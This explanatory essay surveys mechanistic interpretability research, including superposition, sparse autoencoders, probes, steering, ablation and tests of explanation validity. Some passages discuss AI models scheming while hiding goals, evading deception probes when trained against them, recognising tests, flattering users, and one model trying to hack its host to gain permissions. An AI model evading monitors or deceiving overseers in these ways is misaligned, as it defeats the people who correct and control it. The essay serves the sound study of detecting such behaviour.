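# Mechanistic interpretability as a research bet: full understanding of neural networks or near-term tools

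## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what are the two strategies?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the numbers it computes between input and output, and the connections that produce them. Introducing an interview with the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda in September 2025, Robert Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Researchers disagree about the goal. Some want to understand fully how a network computes what it does, which would be very valuable but may be impossible. Others build tools that help with the safety of today's models, and accept an incomplete understanding if the tools work.

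### Inside a language model

Given some text, a large language model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (a word or word fragment) is to come next. Most such models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer first turns each token of the input into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. Each layer of the network computes something from this list and adds the result back to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

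Attention heads and neurons do most of the computing. An attention head moves information between tokens and can, for example, copy a name into the stream above a pronoun that refers to it. A neuron works on one token at a time. It computes a single number, its activation, from the current total and adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream in proportion to that activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

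Researchers use "activation" for both the single number of a neuron and the lists of numbers in the stream. A list of two numbers marks a point on a plane, and a list of four thousand marks a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. This is why much of the field's vocabulary is geometric, such as "directions" inside a model.

Developers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, and training then adjusts billions of numerical weights, a little at a time, until the network predicts well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with twenty-nine authors, notes that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result. Anyone who has the weights can inspect them all and record every activation. But unlike code written by a programmer, the weights have no variable names, comments or division into functions.

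Readers also can't safely guess a network's algorithm by asking how a person would do the task. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add 9 and 5, then subtract 12. The network instead learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

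The word "mechanistic" distinguishes the field from older work on explaining AI systems. In that work, some researchers build models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees. Others ask why a complex model made a particular decision, for instance which pixels led it to label a photograph as a fish. Sharkey and colleagues use "mechanistic" for research on how a model solves a whole class of problems. Researchers usually do this by reverse engineering. They break the network into parts, which has turned out to be the hard step, then form a hypothesis about what each part does and test it.

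### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. For example, many language models represent whether a noun is singular or plural, and researchers have found a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to this feature. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In an image model, for example, detectors for wheels and windows can feed a detector for cars.

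That kind of example comes from the circuits programme, which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues set out in 2020 in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*. They studied an image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron, and traced the connections between neurons whose roles they could name. The approach works well if each neuron stands for one feature, but many did not seem to. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls the most famous exception, a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

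Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the terminology, cites an attempt to use one language model, GPT-4, to write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of an older one, GPT-2. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) got explanations that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activation. That figure depends on GPT-4's ability as well as on the neurons, since a neuron may have a clear role that GPT-4 failed to describe. Still, researchers who hoped to work out a model's algorithm neuron by neuron had few good explanations to use. Attention heads also mix several roles.

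The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks do this under certain conditions.

A network can store three features, A, B and C, in only two numbers by giving each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. To store an input, the network adds up the arrows of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored point and that feature's arrow, which measures how far the point lies along the arrow. The dot product of any two of these arrows is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5, so each feature that is present shifts the readouts of the other two by −0.5. ReLU, an operation neural networks already contain, then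 sets any negative readout to zero.

| Features present | Raw readouts of A, B, C | After the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the cut-off removes all the interference and the network recovers its input exactly. When A and B are both present, the network recovers each at half its true value. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the network stores nothing.

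Whether the overlap helps depends on how often features occur together. The alternative is to give A and B perpendicular axes and leave out C. Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and we score both schemes by squared error. Leaving out C gives an error of 1 whenever C is present. The triangle gives an error of 0.5 when exactly two features are present, because two readouts are each off by a half, and an error of 3 when all three are present. If each feature independently appears in 5% of inputs, the average error per input is 0.05 when C is left out and about 0.004 with the triangle, less than a tenth as much. If each appears in half of all inputs, the averages are 0.5 and about 0.56, so the network does better without superposition. The overlap therefore helps when features are rarely present, which researchers call sparse.

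Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on sparsity in networks trained on synthetic data. When features were common, a network with two dimensions kept only the two most important. When features were sparse, it represented more of them, arranging five equally important features in a regular pentagon. Without the cut-off, superposition never helped, however sparse the features were. Real models have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with a few thousand neurons could in principle hold a very large number of sparse features with little interference between any two.

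If a network does this, it has more features than neurons, so some neurons must take part in several features, which makes them polysemantic. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a tiny network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. An efficient solution has some neurons respond to x + y and others to x − y. Someone who varied x and y separately would call these neurons polysemantic, yet there are only two features and nothing is in superposition. Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity that researchers observe, and in autumn 2026 Cammarata, one of the people who had first proposed it, attacked it. Elhage and colleagues had themselves said it was very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

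For some years, though, most of the field treated superposition as the problem to solve. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described it as the challenge his team was trying to resolve to lay a foundation for everything else. If neurons are the wrong units, researchers need another way to identify the features.

### The tools

The tool that researchers turned to in 2023 was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Write x for a list of activations. The SAE looks for an approximation of the form

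x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction in the dictionary and each f says how strongly that feature is present. The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers, as the superposition hypothesis would require. Training penalises the SAE for two things, a poor match to x and too many non-zero strengths, so the result is a compromise between accuracy and brevity. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given entry is active and try to name it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement of strategy by that laboratory's interpretability team, mentions a discovery of this kind: features that separate the people and things a model has facts about from those it does not.

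Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) made the method prominent. The paper studied a one-layer model, and a person scored how well a proposed explanation fitted each unit, out of 14. Cammarata reports that the median neuron scored 0, while the dictionary's features scored far higher. However, an SAE is a separate model that approximates the original. It always misses some part of x, so the dictionary doesn't capture what the network does with that part.

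Other tools start from something a researcher already wants to find or change. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. To build a probe for deception, they might record a model's activations while it gives honest and dishonest answers, find the direction that best separates the two sets, and monitor that direction when the model is in use. A probe can take very little compute to run. But it detects a correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that the network may not use the information the probe finds.

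Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising a test, so that they could learn more from their safety tests about how the model behaves when it does not suspect it is being tested. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

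Ablation means switching off part of a network, or replacing its value with an average, to see what changes. It provides causal evidence, which a probe does not. For example, if one direction controls whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, deleting that direction should make the chatbot comply. Google DeepMind cites this prediction as a good way to test a claim about mechanism.

Few of the tools in use today start from neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most current tools are built on SAE-style learned features, directions in the residual stream (which probes and steering use), or separate models that describe activations in ordinary language.

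### Two ideas of success

Ambitious interpretability is research that aims to understand fully how a network computes what it does, and it counts the explanation itself as success. Gao (2025), a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, makes the case for it in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the version that Anthropic's team pursued for years, which was to decompose a model into interpretable components and then describe how those components interact to produce its behaviour.

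Gao grants that nobody has a watertight definition of "fully" understanding a network, so researchers who pursue full understanding measure their progress by faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the network really performs. They can test an explanation of a feature by predicting the feature's activations from the explanation alone, substituting the predictions for the real values, and checking whether the model performs worse. They can test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. A project can score well on faithfulness without having helped with any safety problem.

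Researchers who pursue near-term interpretability study a network's internals and judge their work by how useful it is on present safety problems. Google DeepMind calls its version "pragmatic". The team picks a goal that would matter for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. It then looks for a proxy task, which is a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the goal, such as suppressing one instance of that behaviour in one current model. The team judges its work by progress on this task, whatever method it uses.

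The Sonnet 4.5 episode shows how far verdicts on the same work can diverge under the two strategies. Google DeepMind's team treats it as a model of good practice, while saying that the researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of what was going on inside. By the ambitious standard, they had barely started, because they could change the model's behavior but could not explain how it recognizes a test or what else their intervention affected.

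Most projects fall between these extremes. Gao's own group trains small models with very few connections, whose circuits a person can often understand completely in a day. Anthropic's circuit tracing maps chains of features in large commercial models, and Gao counts it as ambitious work that gives up some rigour for scale. Google DeepMind's favourite examples of proxy tasks include a game in which one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to discover it. The game tests understanding regardless of which strategy the researchers follow. The DeepMind team also advises starting any project with the simplest methods, including reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is a black-box method, one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and the team says that its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

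The field's definition of its purpose covers both strategies. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish other practical goals. Researchers pursuing the ambitious strategy aim for that kind of prediction, while those pursuing the other are content with practical uses.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the ambitious end of the range exists, arguing that a model has absorbed more detail about the world than any person can hold. Taking the questions one at a time does not help much, because being certain of even one answer requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn it. An ambitious researcher could settle for answers that are considerably more reliable than those from near-term methods, but the commenter questioned why that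 weaker aim should be called ambitious. The objection is a reason to doubt "full understanding" as a literal target, but much less a reason to doubt the research, and the commenter wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue.

Both camps use the same tools. Researchers built SAEs hoping to catalogue every feature, and auditors now use them to look for hidden goals. Researchers use ablation to test a circuit in a small model or a refusal direction in a commercial one. Google DeepMind's team announced its move to near-term work in December 2025, and Anthropic's team followed a year later. Neither had to learn new techniques. Google DeepMind's team also described ambitious work as "one bet among several" and did not call for it to stop.

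The current disagreement is over goals and how to measure progress. Gao wants the field to adopt increasingly strict tests of its explanations. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, which Gao thinks leaves plenty of room to improve and provides plenty of feedback. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work the same way as all other work, by how much it helps with tasks. Its team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and reduced the error with which they approximate a model's activations, but then couldn't tell what a lower but still non-zero error implied about how useful an SAE was.

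Proxy tasks have a similar weakness, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that reacts only when a model internally represents something like "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss every strategic deception that matters.

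## What would full understanding of a network make possible?

A lie detector for a neural network can miss the deceptions that matter because nobody knows what it leaves out. Researchers who aim for full understanding hope that a complete enough account of a network would have no such gaps. They give several arguments for trying, some of which depend on far more understanding than others.

### Ruling out dangerous behaviour

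Olah has the boldest hope, which is to help safety researchers show that a model will never lie to its users or manipulate them. That is a claim about every input the model could receive, but machine learning normally measures average performance on a known range of inputs, which gives little evidence about inputs nobody thought of. Olah suggests checking the model's features instead, because they form a finite list, while nobody can list every possible input. If everything the model does depends on its features, a researcher who has checked them all has learned something about all of its behaviour.

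Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of failure. It can work only if the list of features is complete, people can review all of it, and they recognise a dangerous feature when they see one.

Trying to list all of a network's features assumes that there is a definite list to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the general form of this assumption: neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. If so, two teams analysing the same network should arrive at similar lists. But Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field, reports that teams mapping the same model with SAEs got different results. Features that had seemed crisp also turned out to be vague. For example, one labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring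 text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. SAEs may be poor instruments, or there may be no single list; these results are consistent with either explanation. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a debate between two researchers, Charbel-Raphaël objects that the procedure for enumerating features is itself very poorly specified.

Going through the list would also be hard, because Olah expected a large language model to have even more features than neurons, of which it has millions. The hope is that features are organised in a way that lets people understand them without studying each one. In vision models, many features form families that vary along one dimension, such as orientation or hue, and the circuits connecting them vary in the same way. Some language models have neurons for "token X in language Y", which looks like a family with two variables.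 Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand through its structure without reading every entry. However, most of the evidence comes from vision models, and Olah expected superposition to hide similar structure in language models until researchers could undo it.

AI systems could also read the features for us. Olah would accept this if necessary but worries about relying on one AI to audit another, partly because interpretability would then be more likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

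Recognising a dangerous feature may be the hardest part. Astral Codex Ten describes a case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain permissions. An SAE showed that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did this. An inspector would surely have flagged both. But when the researchers suppressed them, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using these features to recognise risks and hold back. An inspector can't tell from a feature's name how the network uses it. For example, any model that can follow a detective story needs some representation of lying, so finding one doesn't show that the model lies. An inspector would therefore need to understand the circuits as well as the features, which is a much larger job than reading a list.

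### Finding causes and predicting failures

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that mechanistic understanding would help AI researchers the way a debugger helps programmers. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values and guessing what went wrong, but each attempt teaches them only a little. A debugger shows the program's internal state as it runs, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao argues that this kind of access would be especially useful when researchers suspect scheming, meaning that a model behaves well for now while pursuing hidden goals. A scheming model and an honest one could give identical answers on every test, and researchers could then tell them apart only by examining their internals.

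This argument assumes that researchers can read the difference correctly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for finding the root causes of bad behaviour, but only "if we trusted interpretability". Olah uses image classifiers to show how that trust can be misplaced. These networks contain a dog-head detector, and the layer before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe can combine those earlier detectors to predict dog heads very accurately, so a researcher looking for a dog-head detector will "find" one in a layer that doesn't have it. Olah's remedy is to start with small circuits, where a claim can become a question of mathematics, and build up from there. This is slow, but the dog-head example is a good reason to want more than probes.

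Both optimists and sceptics cite an episode from April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. Goodfire, an interpretability company, points out in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that expert testers had felt something was off before the release. It argues that better debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace that feeling to a cause. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes how people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the cause through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. Potts's account is better evidence, because Goodfire's argument relies on tools that did not exist. But users could see this fault, whereas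 a scheming model may show no visible fault to investigate.

Gao also argues that advanced AI systems will probably look very different from today's, and that an alignment method that works now could stop working without warning. People sometimes fix software by toggling settings until the error disappears, without knowing what would bring it back. A developer who knows why a method works is more likely to predict which changes would break it. Olah makes a similar point with the ideal gas law, which describes how gases behave without reference to molecules. The law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting this requires a theory of the molecules.

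How much of what researchers learn about one model applies to the next depends partly on universality, the idea that the same features and circuits recur across networks. Olah hopes this is true, and many features do recur across vision models. If universality is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. If future systems are very different, as Gao assumes, principles become more valuable than tricks, but a catalogue of one model's circuits also goes out of date faster. General methods and recurring patterns seem most likely to last. A commenter who thinks full understanding is unattainable still judged many of the ambitious projects more likely than near-term ones to carry over to very different AIs.

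There is some evidence that understanding leads to better engineering. Potts points to induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Their discovery helped researchers design better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. In August 2025, however, Potts conceded that he had no success story for safety, and that most safety gains seemed to have come from behavioural testing, adjustments to training and good software design. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed soon afterwards, but it did not depend on anything close to full understanding.

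### Training against a monitor

Another commenter on Gao's essay adds an argument about penalising a model in training whenever a probe detects an unwanted concept. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a network with three neurons represents "cat" by the activations 0.8, 0 and 0.35, and the probe looks for that direction. If representing cats helps the network predict text, training can move the concept to a different direction, where it still helps but no longer triggers the probe. The same can happen with dishonesty if cheating earns the model more reward, in which case the probe stops working and the model is no more honest than before.

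The commenter argues that this limits every approach that finds a signal and optimises against it. Developers can slow this down, for example by using the probe to choose between training methods rather than as a penalty during training, but the optimisation pressure remains. The commenter thinks ambitious interpretability should ultimately be able to achieve more, because developers who understand the cause of a problem can fix that cause directly, and because the understanding may be harder to evade.

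Whether an explanation of the network is harder to evade depends on how complete it is. If it accounts for everything the network computes, it will still cover a concept that moves, because the network has to represent the concept somewhere to use it. A concept can escape a partial explanation by moving to a part of the computation that the explanation doesn't cover. The argument therefore supports something close to full understanding much more than it supports halfway results. A further comment raises the worst case, in which an AI in effect encrypts its thoughts and researchers might be unable to make sense of its weights and activations despite having all of them.

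Goodfire proposes using an understanding of a model's internals to guide its training, an approach it calls *intentional design*. Researchers would work out from the internals what the model would learn from a given training example, then intervene so that it learns something else. This could prevent unwanted behaviour from developing, rather than penalising it afterwards. Goodfire describes this as a long-term aim, and it would also depend on how much of the learning researchers could see.

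All of this takes time. The commenter considers a research agenda promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, while Goodfire agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence.

### Can researchers tell whether they are getting closer?

Gao argues that full understanding can guide research even though nobody can define it precisely. Nobody has defined artificial general intelligence well either, and work on AI capabilities has still progressed quickly by improving on imperfect benchmarks. Interpretability can use its tests of faithfulness in the same way. Gao does see a problem with incentives, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may get a result that looks no more impressive than an older one. The field therefore has to learn to reward rigour. Good scores alone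 would not show that the programme makes AI safer, so Gao also needs the other arguments.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory-focused research organisation, has proposed an unusually exact standard for explaining a network. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC considers one of these networks explained when its performance can be deduced from its weights, rather than measured by running it on examples and counting the mistakes.

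One of the smallest networks has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, x and then y, and must identify the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller of the two. ARC built an ideal version by hand. After reading the first number, ARC's version holds x and −x, with any negative value set to zero. Subtracting the second value from the first recovers x. After reading the second number, it holds y − x and x − y, again with negatives set to zero. It uses these to compute a score of y − x for the first position and x − y for the second. Given 3 and then 5, it scores the positions 2 and −2 and correctly chooses the first.

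The trained network does nearly the same thing, but for some inputs it weights the two numbers differently, by up to about one part in 2,000, so it can make a mistake when they are almost equal. ARC calculated from this that the network should fail about once in 13,000 attempts, which is very close to the measured rate.

ARC decides whether such an explanation is complete by counting its "surprise" in bits. Checking a yes-or-no fact about the weights that could have gone either way adds one bit, and any performance the explanation fails to account for adds more. ARC considers an understanding full if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, four further comparisons add 4, and two near-equalities add 11 each. The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks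 is plausibly about the amount of optimisation needed from training. Simply checking every case in a deep network would fail this test, because the number of cases grows exponentially and the surprise would soon exceed all the information in the weights.

By this standard, ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but failed. It worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. For example, one roughly tracks the largest number so far, and others use the largest so far with one number left out. ARC used that idea to build its own 22-neuron network, which reaches 99% accuracy. But it could not deduce the trained network's accuracy, because most of the other 11 neurons had denser connections and the small errors in ARC's approximations added up.

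ARC's test is much stricter than the ones Gao's group used to explain circuits in small language models, so failing it does not invalidate those results. But the failure suggests that full understanding of a model with billions of parameters is far away. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) argued for the intermediate target of deducing a model's performance at least as accurately as one could estimate it from random examples, using the same amount of computation. Even this can be surprisingly difficult, according to the talk's abstract.

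### Are neural networks too complex?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers), think mechanistic interpretability starts at too low a level. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Neural networks are also complex systems, with huge numbers of parts that interact weakly and produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. People often can't explain their own choices either, and many drivers would struggle to say why they picked one parking space over the next.

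Their most specific argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, about a paragraph, which is a billion times smaller. If a description that short captured what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. The explanation would most likely omit the unusual cases that follow no simple rule, and many risks arise in those cases.

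Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. In 2021 researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, and these parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, with patterns of activity across many neurons that researchers can identify, strengthen or suppress. This approach, which Hendrycks has worked on, is called representation engineering and is closely related to the probes and steering of near-term interpretability.

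Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Goodfire adds that researchers have perfect access to a network and can run as many controlled experiments as their resources allow. These are real advantages, but they do not answer the objection about length, because being able to measure everything in a network does not make the explanation short. ARC had perfect access to all 432 parameters of the network it studied and still faced this problem.

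Olah answers the point about levels better by comparing circuits to the instructions that a computer's processor executes. Programmers rarely think about these instructions but can examine them when they need to check something. Olah expects most of the interesting work to use larger structures, with circuits as the foundation for checking claims about those structures. Both sides therefore want high-level descriptions, and mainly disagree about whether these need a foundation in circuits. The dog-head example suggests that they sometimes do.

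The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer. Olah wants to show that a model will *never* do certain things, and a single exception would make that claim false. An explanation that leaves out rare exceptions is still useful for many purposes, but this one would have to include them. It could be far longer than a paragraph and still be usable if it were structured, as a database is.

### What could "full understanding" mean?

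Full understanding in the strongest sense would let one person answer any question about a model without handing the work to another system. The commenter who doubted Gao's goal considers this impossible because a model contains so much detail, and nobody in the debate gives a good reason to disagree.

In a weaker sense of full understanding, the person could take one question at a time and spend as long as necessary answering it. The commenter thinks certainty is out of reach here too, and for practical reasons has become less optimistic about even very reliable answers. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which is called self-repair, so a part that matters can look useless. Networks also contain "negative heads", attention heads that act against the answer the rest of the circuit promotes. Both make it easy to draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment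 that seems clear.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of Google DeepMind's strategy, offers a possible answer to the commenter's doubt about calling this weaker aim ambitious. Near-term projects compete with black-box methods, which don't require studying a model's internals. Projects survive if they beat these methods, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Two researchers could therefore start with the same tools and the same modest hopes, but be doing quite different work after a few years of selecting projects in different ways. That seems right, though the difference is in how people choose research, not in what they could eventually know.

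A mathematician in the same discussion asks whether researchers might find separate explanations for different regions of the possible inputs, but no single explanation for all of them. Such explanations would often be enough for debugging, which starts from a particular failure. For a guarantee, researchers would also have to show that the regions together cover every input that matters.

In the third sense, full understanding means explaining a stated share of a model's behaviour, such as 99.9%. Its advantage is that researchers can measure it, provided they say what the share is of. If a model has ten million conversations a day, an explanation that holds in 99.9% of them fails in 10,000. That could be good enough for a developer tracing a common fault, but not for someone looking for a rare deception, which could occur only in those 10,000 conversations.

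ARC's standard fits none of these senses well, because it requires a complete account of one number but not one that a person can read. ARC therefore calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". One intended use is to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to show up in tests. If that worked on a large model, it could support a claim close to Olah's "never" without anyone having to keep the model's details in mind.

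## How can one tell whether an explanation of a network is right?

ARC's networks are small enough that researchers can use an explanation to calculate a number and then check it. Explanations of language models are usually looser claims, such as "this feature represents French text" or "these heads work out which name comes next". Researchers can test these claims in several ways. The easiest tests only show when part of a network is active, and a wrong explanation can pass even the most demanding tests.

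### Checking when a part is active

Researchers usually start by searching a large collection of text for the passages that activate a feature or neuron most strongly. If the top twenty are all in French, they might label the feature "French". But these passages don't show what activates the feature more weakly. It might respond to Italian too, or only to French passages about food. The pattern can also come from the choice of text, as with a BERT neuron whose apparent meaning disappeared on a different dataset.

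A stricter test is whether the label predicts activations on new text. Researchers give the label and some passages to a second language model. In one version, the second model estimates the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. In another version, called fuzzing, which needs less compute, researchers mark some tokens and the second model judges whether the feature was active on them. A good score shows that the label describes when the feature is active, but not that the network uses the feature or even learned it.

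Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and made versions with random weights. They trained SAEs on both versions, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had another language model write and test the labels. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably worse. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, and the scores fell to near chance.

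The labels for the random networks could still be accurate, because random weights preserve some of the structure of the text and an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The SAEs had therefore found something extra in the trained networks that the average score didn't measure.

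Probes have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Their analysis found brain regions that "predicted" the emotions in the photographs, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for the number. The 2025 paper compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT that have random weights. Probes on every layer of the real BERT easily beat guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but none beat the random copies by a statistically significant margin. On identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat the random copies by such a margin.

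A third experiment trained a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. The model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers it starts from, already explained about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through random layers, the probe could still explain about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, significantly so by the end, so they had learned some geography. But a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited those layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

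### Ablating a part

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers ablate it. If the model gets worse at French but not at English, the feature contributes to the model's French, though the experiment doesn't show how. The feature might identify the language, or it might keep activations at the size later layers need to process French.

Even the basic causal claim needs some care. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets out the conditions for making such a claim about one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers have to check that their code really removes the head's contribution. Ablating the head should do more damage than ablating comparable heads, on data that wasn't used to choose the head. The model must also do well enough at the task beforehand that its accuracy can fall. If it already fails, researchers can't learn anything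 about the head from finding no effect.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) combines ablation with prediction. It scores a description of a single weight by how much of the effect of ablating that weight the description accounts for, across the full range of training text. This is a broader test than a single task, since the same weight can have different functions in different circuits.

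### Self-repair

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that in self-repair, the parts that seem to compensate for an ablated one are often following the same rule as before rather than reacting to the damage. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the model's score for the right answer, and a later neuron responds to that signal by subtracting 3, leaving a net contribution of 7. Ablating the first neuron also removes the signal that caused the subtraction, so the score falls by only 7. The second neuron seems to have made up for the other 3, but it stopped subtracting only because the signal was gone. Ahmad and colleagues call the second neuron a counterweight.

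They distinguished counterweights from true backups by turning the signal down in steps. A backup that switches on when the main part fails should do nothing until the signal drops to some threshold, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded in proportion, 52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing the signal. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of the range.

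This is good evidence for counterweights on this task. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions could differ elsewhere. An earlier study by Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Networks can also contain real duplicates, which make ablation even more misleading. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a tiny network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either part holds 1. Ablating either part alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the two of them.

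### Ablating everything else

The opposite experiment keeps a proposed circuit and ablates the rest of the network. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient for it. But the whole network would pass this test, so researchers also want the circuit to be small and necessary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao's group ablated only the few nodes in each circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned such requirements into formal statistical tests. They could remove 20% of the connections from two published circuits with little effect, so those circuits contained unnecessary parts.

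A circuit can meet these requirements without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models and found that circuits built from large components mattered more than random sets of the same size. But these circuits consisted largely of the same blocks of neurons across different tasks. Circuits built from individual neurons were more specific to their task, but they changed from one example of a task to the next.

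The results of these experiments also depend on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. Replacing a part's output with zero could itself disrupt later layers, because the part may never normally output zero. Researchers can instead use the part's average activation, or copy its activation from another input, which is called resampling. Both methods remove information that varies between the inputs and keep information they share.

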